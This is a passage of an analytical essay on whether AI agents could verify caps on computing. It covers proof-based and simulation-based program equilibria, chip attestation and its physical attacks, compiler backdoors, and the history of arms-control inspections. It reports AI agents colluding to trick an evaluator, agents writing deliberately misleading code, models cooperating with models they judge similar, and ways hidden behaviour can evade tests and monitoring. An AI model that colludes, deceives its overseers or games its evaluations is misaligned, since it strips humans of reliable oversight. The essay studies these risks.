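The key step is step 5, which applies Löb's theorem. The theorem's proof relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "if S has a proof, then P is true", which logicians know how to construct. Suppose S has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S has one. Combining this with S gives a proof of P, and by step 4, P is then true. So if S has a proof, P is true. This is S itself, so the reasoning so far is a proof of S. Since S has a proof, P is true, and the whole argument is a proof of P.

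Critch argues that A cannot get the payoff of 4 by building once it knows B will cap. An agent that would do this, even through a last-minute change of mind, has a different program from one that caps. B would have read that program, found no proof that A caps, and built. Against a proof-seeking B, A therefore gets 3 if it caps and 1 if it builds. This argument fails if A can alter itself after B has finished reading.

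### Proofs of limited length

The argument so far lets each program search proofs of any length, which no physical computer can do. Critch's main result is a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches, in which each program checks only proofs of at most *k* characters. Suppose the proof system can prove, for every *k*, that if the statement about the programs with limit *k* has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then the statement is true. Provided *f* grows sufficiently faster than the logarithm of *k*, the statement holds for every *k* above some threshold. The steps of Löb's argument lengthen the proof mostly by the space needed to write down *k*, which grows far more slowly than *k* itself. Above the threshold both programs cap. If the limit is too small for them to complete a proof, both build.

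Critch also shows that the two programs can have different designs and different limits, as long as each caps when it finds a short enough proof that the other will cap. An added comment therefore no longer causes a problem.

Searching for a proof still takes a lot of computation. Critch and colleagues describe the simplest method, which goes through every possible string of characters in alphabetical order and checks whether each is a valid proof. With 100 symbols to choose from, there are 10⁴⁰ strings of 20 characters. Even for a program that always builds, proving that it builds takes more than 10 characters, and they think a billion, or about 200,000 pages, would be ample. Superhuman agents would presumably search more cleverly. They could also hand over a finished proof with their code, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

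### "I keep to the cap if I can prove you will"

As a treaty clause, the proof-seeking program would read "I keep to the cap if I can prove you will". The programs in the model act once, but a cap lasts for years. Each agent would have to prove a statement about the other such as "whatever this agent learns before the next inspection, it will never direct more than the permitted number of operations per second". The proof would also have to cover every successor the other agent might build and every change it might make to itself. Even then, it would not cover a second program that the same owner runs on undeclared machines.

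Under most treaties between states, each party keeps to the limits until it has evidence that the other has broken them. Critch and colleagues define a program that follows the same rule, capping unless it can prove that the other will build. Two of these programs both build, even though each caps by default. If there were a proof that both build, each would find it and build, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof.

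*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled the open problem of what happens when the demanding program meets the trusting one. Swapping the words "cap" and "build" throughout turns each program into the other, and every valid proof stays valid. The two programs must therefore act in opposite ways when they meet. The demanding program never caps alone, so it builds and gets 4, while the trusting one caps and gets 0. Agents that could prove what a rival will do would therefore have good reason to choose the demanding rule. States cannot prove this and act on evidence of past conduct, so the result does not mean that their treaties are badly designed.

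### Running the other program

An agent can also predict another program by running it. But if A and B each simply run the other, neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld's solution is a program that caps immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each level of simulation ends the chain with probability ε. If ε is 0.05, the chain lasts 20 levels on average. The program at the end caps, so every program above it caps too.

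The value of ε can't be too high, because an agent that always builds against this program gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise. Its average payoff is 1 + 3ε, which exceeds the 3 from mutual capping when ε is above two thirds.

Simulation works even on programs that nobody can understand, since it only requires running them. It is also compatible with the proof-based approach. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that any two of four kinds of program, one based on simulation and three on proof, cooperate when their settings are suitable. Only the copy-checking program fails to cooperate with these four. So rival agents would not have to agree in advance on a single method of reading each other's code.

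The method gets harder with three or more parties. Cooper and colleagues note that if every program simulates two others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so for small ε the number of simulations grows without limit. An agent that sees a simulated rival build may also be unable to tell whether that rival broke the agreement first or was punishing another agent for breaking it. A shared source of random numbers solves both problems by letting the programs coordinate how deep the simulations go.

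Simulation also has a particular drawback under a cap on computing. Predicting a rival by running it takes roughly as much computing as the rival itself uses, and the cap is meant to limit the computing available.

### Seeing only part of the other agent

All these results assume that each agent can read all of the other's code. In practice an agent might be able to question another without seeing its internal workings, or might know only which company built it. Duclaux and colleagues model this by replacing the opponent's code with a belief, which is a list of programs the opponent might be and the probability of each. A proof-seeking program then adds up the probabilities of the listed programs that provably cap, and caps if the total reaches a chosen caution level. At a level of 0.8, it caps if it is at least 80 per cent sure that it faces such a program. It is no longer safe from exploitation,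 because its actual opponent may be a program that does not provably cap.

Their central theorem concerns what they call undetectable deviations. A party has them if, whatever program it might submit and whatever it might learn about its opponent, it could substitute a program that looks the same to the other side but takes any action the party chooses. If both parties have undetectable deviations and neither picks its program at random, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game in which neither reads the other's code.

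In the payoff table, each agent gets 3 if both cap. If B then replaces its program with a lookalike that builds, A sees no difference and keeps capping, so B gets 4. Mutual capping is therefore unstable, and mutual building is the only stable outcome. In the stag hunt, a lone builder gets only 2, so B gains nothing by switching and mutual capping stays stable. But mutual capping and mutual building were both already stable without code reading, so the agents still have to rely on trust.

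In the prisoner's dilemma, one opaque party is enough to prevent an agreement. The proof by Duclaux and colleagues implies that a party whose deviations can't be detected will always choose its best reply, which in this game is to build. The other party then does better to build too, however transparent it is.

The theorem does not depend on how much of an agent is visible. An inspector who could read 99 per cent of an agent's code would gain nothing if the remaining 1 per cent could reverse the agent's decision. Tests have the same weakness. Duclaux and colleagues note that if one side sees only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs, the program can do anything on all other inputs. Testing deters cheating only if an agent can't distinguish tests from real situations. In theory, hidden behaviour can escape any testing efficient enough to be practical.

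### An experiment with eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how much transparency cooperation needs. Unlike treaty negotiators, who want agents to cooperate, they worry that AI systems will collude when humans set them to check one another. They took eight short programs, including the proof-seeking program and its trusting mirror image, and worked out what each does against every other in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. A computer proof checker confirmed all the outcomes except those of two pairings, which depend on an unsolved problem in logic.

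With full transparency, they found three kinds of equilibrium: full cooperation, mutual defection, and a mixed one in which both sides cooperate 11 times out of 18. To see which a population would settle on, they simulated evolution, in which programs that earn more than average become more common. Every starting mixture they tried ended in full cooperation. With a larger set of ten programs, 97.5 per cent of starting mixtures did.

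They then varied transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, measuring it as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With a caution level of 0.8 and signals based on behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population cooperated fully at 0.48. At a caution level of 0.5, the threshold for cooperation was 0.14 for signals based on behaviour and 0.07 for signals based on code similarity. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency.

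These thresholds probably do not carry over to a treaty. Nobody had designed the eight programs to fool the signals, but an agent that can write any program could look for a lookalike that fools them. Code similarity is an especially weak signal, because swapping "cap" for "build" in a single line can reverse what a program does while barely changing its text. The single threshold also depends on the answer to the unsolved problem in logic. If the answer is the opposite of the one assumed, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but the change is less clear-cut.

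### AI systems that read and write programs

Experiments have tested whether current language models can understand another agent's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, collected 239 Python programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models to predict from the code whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. To check that the models were reading the logic, the researchers also tested versions without comments or informative class names, and versions in which random strings replaced every name.

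The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6 per cent of the time on the original programs and 84.2 per cent on the scrambled ones. Some weaker models did far better when told to reason step by step. For example, Mistral Small's accuracy on the original programs rose from 40.2 to 79.7 per cent. The models made more mistakes on programs that involve randomness.

If an agent could turn such a reading into 88 per cent confidence that its rival will cap, that would be enough for it to cap in the stag hunt, but not in the version where a lone capper loses 8. The test was also easier than the treaty problem, because the models only had to predict how a program treats an unconditional cooperator.

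Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. After each match, an agent could read its opponent's latest program and write a new one of its own. Each pairing played ten series of ten matches. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone, some only to maximise it, and some to use deception where it helped. Another language model classified what they wrote.

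The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponent's tactics, sometimes copied its logic and rarely tried to exploit it. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote code meant to mislead a reader. The agents that aimed only for a high score mixed attack and defence. The deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents.

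Transparency did not reliably produce cooperation. In simulated evolution on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive ones were both stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, agents that only maximised their score displaced both types. The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, as the agents began adapting between matches. The experiments used two players and perfect transparency, and nobody tried to prove anything about the programs.

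An agent might also cooperate because it expects similar agents to choose as it does. If A believes that B will match its choice with probability *q* and otherwise build, capping yields 3*q* on average and building yields 1, so A should cap if *q* exceeds one third. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Those who count only what A's choice causes think A should still build, because its choice does not change B's.

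In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told each of nine language models how similar it was to its partner, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Without a score, nearly all the models defected every time. Six of them cooperated more as the score rose, reaching full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80 per cent, in 7 cases out of 10. At higher scores its cooperation fell back to zero.

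The models paid little attention to where the similarity score came from. Most responded to a score that supposedly measured agreement on random coin tosses much as they did to one based on moral dilemmas. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 largely discounted the random scores. When Kundu and colleagues asked models to judge how similar they were to another model, the models usually gave high scores, even when the two models' answers to difficult exam questions differed widely. An agent that wanted to cheat could exploit this by learning to answer like its rival.

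Duclaux and colleagues cite reports by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some of the agents ended their own runs to get information for others. All of them came from one developer, so their cooperation is not evidence that rivals with different goals could keep to a treaty.

### How far the theory reaches

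Reading code makes mutual capping possible but does not guarantee it. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every stable outcome of the ordinary game remains a program equilibrium at any level of transparency. If B's program always builds, A can't get more than 1 whatever it submits, so when both agents build, neither gains by switching. A proof-seeking program loses nothing against a builder, because it also builds and gets the same 1. An agent could therefore adopt one first and wait for its rival to do the same.

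Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, sets a more basic limit. No general procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do. Suppose an agent's program runs a long calculation and exceeds the cap only when the calculation ends. Whether it will ever break the treaty depends on whether the calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide that for every program.

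This rules out an inspector that works on every program, but a treaty does not need one. The parties only have to judge programs whose owners want to pass inspection, and those owners can choose programs that are easy to analyse. A proof-seeking agent builds if it finds no proof, so the difficulty makes it miss some agreements but never leads it to hold back while the other side builds.

Even short programs can be hard to verify, depending on how their conditions are worded. Duclaux and colleagues describe one that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is the trusting program. It therefore cooperates only when its search for that proof fails, and a proof that the search fails may be longer than the search itself. It is still unknown whether the proof-seeking program would cooperate with it. Treaty clauses of the form "I cap if I find X" may therefore be easier to certify than "I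 cap unless I find X".

The bigger obstacle is that today's AI agents are not short programs. Their behaviour comes mostly from a neural network, a very large array of numbers set by training rather than by a programmer. Another agent could copy and run those numbers, but Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large network. Simulation still works in principle, but like testing, it shows only what the network does in the situations someone thought to simulate.

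One reply is that agents could make it easier for others to prove how they will behave. Critch and colleagues argue that proof-seeking agents give others an incentive to do so. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that can prove it will cap gets 3 against a proof-seeker, while one that would cap but can't prove it gets at most 1. Superhuman agents might be able to redesign themselves to get the higher payoff. An easier option is to leave the network as it is and have a short program, whose behavior can be proved, control the machines the network can use. The proof would then cover only what passes through that program. The network might still get around the cap by persuading people to buy chips for it or by finding a flaw in the controlling program.

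Another option is to make neural networks readable, which is the aim of interpretability research. Researchers can already identify some of the concepts a large model represents and trace parts of its calculations, but they can't prove from its weights how it will behave. Duclaux and colleagues expect such tools to help agents reason about each other, but say much work remains before their theory applies to large networks. It is unknown whether superhuman agents could close the gap, since they would be better at interpreting networks but would have to interpret more complex ones.

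Constitutions and published laws are something like readable code for human institutions, and the theory of program equilibrium covers them too. But officials have to apply those texts, and a rival can't prove what the officials will do. AI agents that were legible to each other could judge a rival's intentions by checking proofs. An agent facing a rival built like today's neural networks would still have to infer intentions from behaviour, as governments do.

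## Checking that the code shown is the code that runs

Suppose agent A gives agent B the text of a proof-seeking program. B reads it, finds the proof it needs and caps. But nothing so far ensures that A's machines run that program, and they may run one that always builds. A party that can show one program and run another can deviate undetectably in the way Duclaux and colleagues described, so mutual capping is unstable in the prisoner's dilemma.

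In an online exchange about bargaining between AIs, one sceptic argued that agents could never verify each other's code. The sceptic claimed that an agent can fake any source code it shows, and that the more capable two agents are, the harder it is for them to prove anything to each other. Each would therefore always suspect the other of cheating, and its safest course would be to destroy the other. The sceptic allowed an exception for two instances of the same code, but thought cheating was possible even then.

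The argument is right about text, since a file alone gives B no information about a machine. But A can offer other evidence by letting B physically examine A's machines, request reports from chips that A did not make, or watch A build the machines. B's ability to detect forgeries also grows along with A's ability to make them.

### How a chip reports what it runs

In attestation, a machine produces evidence of which software it is running. Processors from Intel and AMD already offer it for programs inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected region that even the machine's own operating system cannot read or alter. A typical user is a company that rents a computer in someone else's data centre and doesn't want to rely on the owner's honesty.

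1. The maker puts a secret signing key in each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but producing one takes the secret key.
2. When a program loads, the chip computes a measurement, which is a short fingerprint of the code and data. Changing one character of the code changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two programs with the same one.
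3. The checker sends a fresh random number. The chip signs it together with the measurement, so the owner cannot pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The checker uses the maker's certificate to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip. It then compares the measurement with the fingerprint of the program it expects.

If everything matches, the checker has evidence that the remote machine started with the approved software. The strength of that evidence depends on the chip's design, up-to-date reference fingerprints and trust in the manufacturer's signing system, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which proposes attestation for a much less hostile setting.

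Under a treaty, B could read the short program that controls A's machines, compute its fingerprint and request a report from every registered chip. B could also fingerprint the numbers that make up A's neural network. This would not help B understand the network, but it would reveal any change since the last check. A clause requiring agents to give notice when they alter themselves would need such a check.

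The measurement describes the program at the moment it loads. If the program later fetches new instructions from elsewhere, the measurement stays the same, so B also has to check the code to confirm that the program accepts no such instructions.

### Who made the chip and who holds it

A valid report proves only that someone with a valid key signed it. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the design of attestation does not stop a chip maker and a spy agency from working together to issue valid reports for a fake machine. They could not necessarily read what runs inside genuine machines, but they could add an impostor to a network without anyone noticing. For a treaty, the main danger is an impostor that reports the wrong program. If one party owns the chip factory, it can make its chips attest to any program it likes. Honest mistakes can also make forgery possible. The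 survey describes a design flaw in some processors that let an attacker forge reports using software alone.

Attestation can also fail if an attacker has physical access to the machine. In 2025 researchers published practical attacks of this kind on commercial trusted execution environments, which are protected regions of a chip. Cloud services, finance and defence contractors rely on these regions in chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, according to Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can sign false reports, which "completely invalidates attestation guarantees", according to *πCreds* (2026).

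AMD acknowledged one of the attacks in a security bulletin dated 28 October, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and said it planned no mitigation because it does not claim that its product resists physical attacks. The situation had not improved much a year later, when Sakurai (2026) judged in *TEE Anchor* that waiting for robust hardware fixes was not realistic. An earlier line of consumer processors had resisted this kind of attack, but its maker discontinued it, partly for performance reasons.

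Sakurai's stopgap is for the checker to find out which organisation looks after the machine, since the attacks require physical access to it. Ordinary attestation cannot show this. In his scheme, the organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its chips, and the checker confirms that the identifier in the chip's report matches the one in the certificate. This added about five milliseconds to each check in his tests. The scheme assumes that the organisation keeps attackers away from its own machines.

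That assumption fails in a treaty because A houses the machines and has a reason to tamper with them, so a certificate from A would be worthless to B. The machines would have to be somewhere that both parties, or someone both trust, could watch them continuously.

In Sakurai's scheme, a forged report still carries the identity of the chip whose key A stole, so each theft lets A lie about only one registered machine. To cheat on a large scale, A would have to attack its machines one by one, which would be laborious for a human thief but probably routine for an agent with automated workshops.

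### A compiler that hides what it does

The measurement covers machine code, the instructions that a chip carries out, but B reads source code, which a program called a compiler translates into machine code. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson showed that a compiler can insert behavior that does not appear in the source code.

Ken Thompson first altered a compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, the result also accepted a password he had chosen. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed, so he added a second alteration, which took effect when the compiler translated its own source and put both alterations into the new copy. After compiling this version once, he could delete both alterations from the source. From then on, the clean source produced a corrupt compiler, which in turn produced a corrupt login program,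 and neither program's source showed any trace of the change.

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He demonstrated this with a compiler, but he could have used any program that handles other programs, down to the microcode inside a processor. He warned that the alteration is harder to detect at lower levels.

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) gave a partial answer 25 years later. Suppose B distrusts A's compiler, which A made by having the compiler translate its own source. B translates the same source with an unrelated compiler. The result should behave like A's compiler, although its machine code will differ, since two compilers rarely translate a program in the same way. B then uses this result to translate the source again. Compilers that behave alike give the same output, so the second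 result should match A's compiler bit for bit. A mismatch means that A's compiler does something its source doesn't show, or that its output varies from one run to the next. A match means that the compiler is faithful to its source, unless B's own compiler contains the same trick.

Rivals are well placed to use this test because B can write its own compiler without A's involvement. Customers who all buy their tools from a few suppliers may struggle to find two compilers with independent histories. Once A's compiler has passed, B can use it to compile A's treaty program and learn which fingerprint to expect from A's chips. B still has to read the source code for any tricks written there, and run the whole test on a computer it trusts.

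A neural network's weights are not compiled from source code. The machine loads them as they are, so B can fingerprint them directly. Thompson's problem still applies to the software that runs the network and to the program that controls what the network can access.

### The same question about chips

Wheeler's comparison has no easy equivalent for hardware. B can read a chip's design, but A may control the factory that makes the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check limits on AI, concludes that a party that doesn't trust the designer has to verify both that the manufactured chip matches the design and that the design contains no backdoor.

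One way to check manufactured chips is to take a random sample, strip the chips down layer by layer and scan each layer. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, with features a few nanometres across, and the study considers whether this would be too slow to catch tampering in time. Scanning also destroys the chip, so B would have to judge the installed chips by others from the same batch. If A had altered one chip in a hundred, a random sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip 95 per cent of the time. B would still have to recognise the alteration, and *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (Philippe and d'Errico, 2020) points out that a tamperer can work below the level of individual transistors.

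Some proposals for agreements between states would rerun a sample of each side's AI work in a data centre that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart say it is unclear what would create that trust. Neither side could rule out that one of the many companies in the supply chain, such as Nvidia, TSMC or Micron, had introduced a weakness. Processors with openly published designs are far slower than the best AI chips. Scher and Thiergart think that a trusted centre might take years of collaboration, but that several layers of ordinary security might be enough even with chips that neither side trusts.

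### Equipment that both superpowers could trust

Arms controllers faced the same difficulty with much simpler machines. In 1978 the United States was considering a scheme that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Simmons (1998) recounts in *The history of subliminal channels* that the Soviet Union would have needed signed messages that it could verify and the Americans could not forge. The Americans, as hosts, needed to be sure that the messages carried only the agreed content.

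Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, found that the signatures could carry hidden information. The host could decrypt a message, find exactly the expected content and still miss what was hidden in the signature. Ten hidden bits would have been enough to identify one silo in a thousand. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985), Simmons explained that detecting such a channel can be as hard as breaking the cipher.

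In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) launched the Trilateral Initiative, under which inspectors would confirm that plutonium from weapons programmes was what the host country declared, without learning how the weapons worked. The three parties tried to build an instrument that would take its measurements behind a barrier and show the inspectors only a yes or a no. Both sides had to be able to trust the instrument, because it could be built to leak secrets to the inspectors or to show yes whatever it measured.

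The host's concern largely decided who would build the instrument. Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, explained in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that each instrument would have to come from the country that was going to use it, and that the country would certify it against espionage. These restrictions ruled out the agency's normal methods for confirming that its equipment was genuine. He called this confirmation the agency's most challenging task.

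*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes an instrument that engineers tried to make so simple that there would be little room to hide anything. They specified minimal software, stored in memory that nobody could rewrite, and no hard drives. In open mode, inspectors could test the instrument on unclassified samples and see all the data, while in secure mode they saw only the answer. The measuring parts received no signal indicating the mode, which gave inspectors some assurance that the instrument would behave the same way in both.

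The two American prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode. Engineers spent a long time tracing them because diagnostic information was available only in open mode. The faults were accidental, but a rigged instrument could have produced the same pattern.

By late 2002 the American and Russian governments had declared the project a success and ended it, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, a summary of a talk at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The two countries were supposed to negotiate agreements to put the method into practice, but they never did. The unsolved trust problem does not fully explain this, since both governments had changed and lost interest. But the technical problem remained. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement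 of nuclear weapons*, found that almost thirty years of research had produced no widely accepted instrument, because it is so hard to show that a device has no hidden switches.

They built their prototype around the 6502, a 1970s processor with about 4,200 transistors. It is simple, and its designers had no reason to sabotage future weapons inspections. An Nvidia H100, the AI chip that Scher and colleagues use as their unit, has about 80 billion transistors, some 19 million times as many. Philippe and d'Errico went further than the 6502 prototype and proposed sensors with no electronics. Such sensors could help measure a data centre's waste heat, but it is hard to see how they could be used to identify the program a chip is running.

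The idea of a small trusted part may still apply. A simple chip that both agents have examined could run the short controlling program and cut off the fast chips' power or network connections when they break the rules. The agents would have to trust the simple chip and its wiring, but the fast chips could stay opaque. Nobody has built such a system for two hostile parties.

Naci Cankaya's draft proposal for checking AI agreements between states avoids shared electronics, so each party has to trust only its own chips. A passive optical device splits the light in every cable leaving a data centre and sends a copy of the traffic to the inspector's computer. The inspector picks some of the outputs, and both sides repeat the calculations behind them on their own machines. A different result would suggest that the data centre had not been running what its owner declared. The draft is at an early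 stage, and one gap matters especially for superhuman agents. They could use a great deal of computing for planning without sending anything out of the building, leaving the inspector no traffic to audit.

### Rebuilding each agent while the other watches

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, suggested that two AIs meeting for the first time could prove their code to each other by each rebuilding itself from scratch on new machines while the other monitored the work. Neither would have to work out what the other's old machines contain, because it would watch the new ones being built and see which code went into them. Dai called the required technology *secure joint construction*.

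He argued that merging requires the same technology. Two agents that want to merge bargain until they agree on a decision procedure. They then build a joint successor, each watching to make sure it follows this procedure, before transferring their resources to it and shutting down. In both cases the watching party sees what a builder sees of its own creation. Another participant had made a similar point against the claim that source code can always be faked, arguing that an agent that builds a new agent inside an environment it controls can see all of the new agent's inner workings.

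The contributor cousin_it asked for a rigorous model, such as a tournament programmable in Python, in which two simple programs carry out joint construction without relying on a comparison of their source code. The programs should start out disposed to agree, but neither should be able to verify this about the other by reading its code.

Dai replied with a simplified game, which adds a trusted construction service to the prisoner's dilemma.

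1. Each player sends the service a text.
2. The service builds one machine for each distinct text it receives, with that text as the machine's program. If both players send the same text, it builds a single machine.
3. Each player decides whether to transfer its resources to a machine. If it does, the machine makes all of that player's moves.
4. The machines, and any player that kept its resources, play the prisoner's dilemma.

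In the equilibrium Dai describes, both players send the same program and transfer their resources. The program caps if both have done this and otherwise builds. With the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 3. If A sends a different program, or sends the agreed one but keeps its resources, the agreed program builds and A gets at most 1, so neither player gains by deviating alone. As with code reading, the outcome where both build and get 1 each is also stable.

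The service still compares texts, but the comparison is much less brittle than in the copy-checking program. Two agents with different goals and unreadable code can bargain over a short program and send identical copies of it, without either having to understand the other's code. That deals with the hardest condition cousin_it set. But the game assumes that the construction service exists, which is what the sceptic doubts, so it leaves open how two agents could get secure joint construction. Dai and cousin_it continued the discussion in private.

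### Machines that nobody rebuilt

In Dai's game a player transfers either everything or nothing. In practice, A might bring 90 of its 100 machines to the construction site and leave ten running elsewhere. The agreed program would treat this as a full transfer and cap. If the other ten machines were enough to gain an advantage, A could build with them and still get its payoff of 4. By watching the construction, B learns only about the machines on the site, so the parties would also need a way to find machines that A never declared.

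The agents would also have to trust the parts and tools used to build the new machines. In principle they could start with tools simple enough for both to inspect and use them to make better ones, but advanced chips need a long chain of specialised factories, and nobody has rebuilt that chain under observation. A cheaper method is to buy a large batch of ordinary chips, let each party pick some at random to take apart, and use the rest. An outside maker would find it hard to tamper only with the chips that end up in the new machines. Random checks don't help if the whole batch carries an alteration that neither party can recognise, or that one party planted.

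The agent that shuts down or hands over its resources first is vulnerable to the other, and if they try to act simultaneously, each is tempted to hold back at the last moment. The agents could instead transfer their resources in small steps. If each hands over 1 per cent at a time and stops when the other does, the one that moves first risks only 1 per cent at each step.

Someone has to keep watching the rebuilt machine after the handover. The physical attacks of 2025 require only access to a finished machine, so an agent left alone with the rebuilt one could undo the work its rival had witnessed.

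Superhuman agents would probably be much better than the Trilateral engineers at designing chips that are easy to inspect, and at scanning them. They would also be better at concealment, and because one undetected alteration is enough to cheat, an examiner has to rule out every possible one. An agent that wants to pass inspection can make this easier by choosing hardware so simple that there are few places to hide anything, as Kütt and Glaser did. Simpler hardware computes more slowly, which the archive-keeper could probably accept, but it would be a serious drawback for an agent that wanted all the speed its cap allowed.

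The United States and Russia had to trust monitoring equipment because neither could take the other's government apart and rebuild it under supervision. AI agents may be able to take themselves apart and rebuild themselves this way, but they would then have to trust the parts they started with and the guard on the finished machines.

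## Finding holdings that were never declared

An agent that watches a rival rebuild its machines can miss whatever the rival keeps elsewhere, as weapons inspectors can. Iraq and the Soviet Union each ran a large secret weapons programme for years while party to a treaty that banned it, and physical evidence alone did not expose either one.

### Iraq's calutrons

The IAEA's routine checks covered only nuclear material that a country had declared, so inspectors in Iraq could confirm that its declaration was correct but not that it was complete. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, promising not to make nuclear weapons. The IAEA inspected its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, twice a year, but the inspected areas took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to Thorne (1992) in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*. From 1982, Iraqi physicists elsewhere on the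 site developed calutrons, machines that use magnets to separate the uranium needed for a bomb from the rest. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimate that the whole programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and may have cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council made Iraq accept inspections anywhere in the country. In May the first team visited Tarmiya, a bombed complex north of Baghdad where Iraq claimed to have made transformers. The Iraqis had stripped the buildings, but they could not hide a 175-megawatt substation, which was far too large for making transformers. While the team was still in the country, an electrical engineer fled Iraq and said he had worked on a huge calutron project. American analysts had discounted this possibility because the United States had found calutrons slow and inefficient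 in the 1940s, according to *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*.

Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha, which turned out to be calutron magnets. Inspectors tracked them to a military camp, but guards kept the team out for three days, and by then the camp was empty. On 28 June the inspectors arrived at another camp without warning. From a water tower they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Colleagues chased the convoy and photographed it while Iraqi security men shot at them. Nine days later Iraq declared its enrichment work and nearly 400 tonnes of unreported uranium. It still denied designing a bomb until September, when inspectors acting on an intelligence tip found the design records in two Baghdad buildings. Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days, but some 70,000 pages eventually reached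 Vienna.

Inspectors could tell from the substation that Iraq was lying about Tarmiya, the engineer told them what the site was for, and the papers showed that the uranium was meant for a weapon. They would not have learned all this so quickly if Iraq had not lost a war. Even then, they missed a crash programme to make a bomb, which Iraq had started after invading Kuwait in 1990. They learned of it only in August 1995, after General Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. According to an IAEA report from that year, Iraq had withheld material on his instructions.

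A more open-minded search might have found the calutrons earlier. In *Iraq's calutrons* (2001), the physicist André Gsponer claims to have concluded in 1979 that Iraq intended to build them. But Iraq ordered the magnets' iron cores from foreign suppliers as rough castings and did the final machining itself, so the orders did not reveal what the parts were for.

### The Soviet biological programme

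The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972, did not provide for inspections. Britain's draft had included verification provisions, but the United States and the Soviet Union deleted them, according to University of Maryland slides (2013). The Soviet Union ratified the treaty and declared that it had no biological weapons, but around the time of signing it had begun a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

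Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation with about 45 facilities. Each institute told the public that it did civilian research, and told staff with some clearance that it worked on defence against germ weapons. About 15 per cent of the work was civilian, to support the public story. At Vector, a virus institute with 4,200 staff, 30 people had the clearance to know that the work was offensive, though many others probably guessed.

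Overhead photographs helped little. A 1965 CIA study used U-2 spy plane photographs of the test island and suggested that there might be no offensive programme, partly because people seemed to be living downwind. Times Higher Education's *Will plague and pox be the weapons of choice in future?* describes the 1989 defection of Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Biopreparat institute, as the most important event for Western governments. Pasechnik confirmed what British intelligence already suspected, according to The Spectator (1993). Biopreparat's deputy director, Kanatjan Alibekov, defected in 1992. Chas (2022) writes that the full extent of the programme emerged only after these two defections.

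History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* describes documents showing that Soviet officials kept hiding the programme even after Pasechnik left. Foreign visits to Biopreparat sites began in 1991 and supported the defectors' accounts, but Russia never opened its three military institutes. The University of Maryland slides list the institutes' activities since 1992 as an unresolved question. The slides also dispute part of Alibekov's story about germ-carrying missiles, so defectors' claims need checking too.

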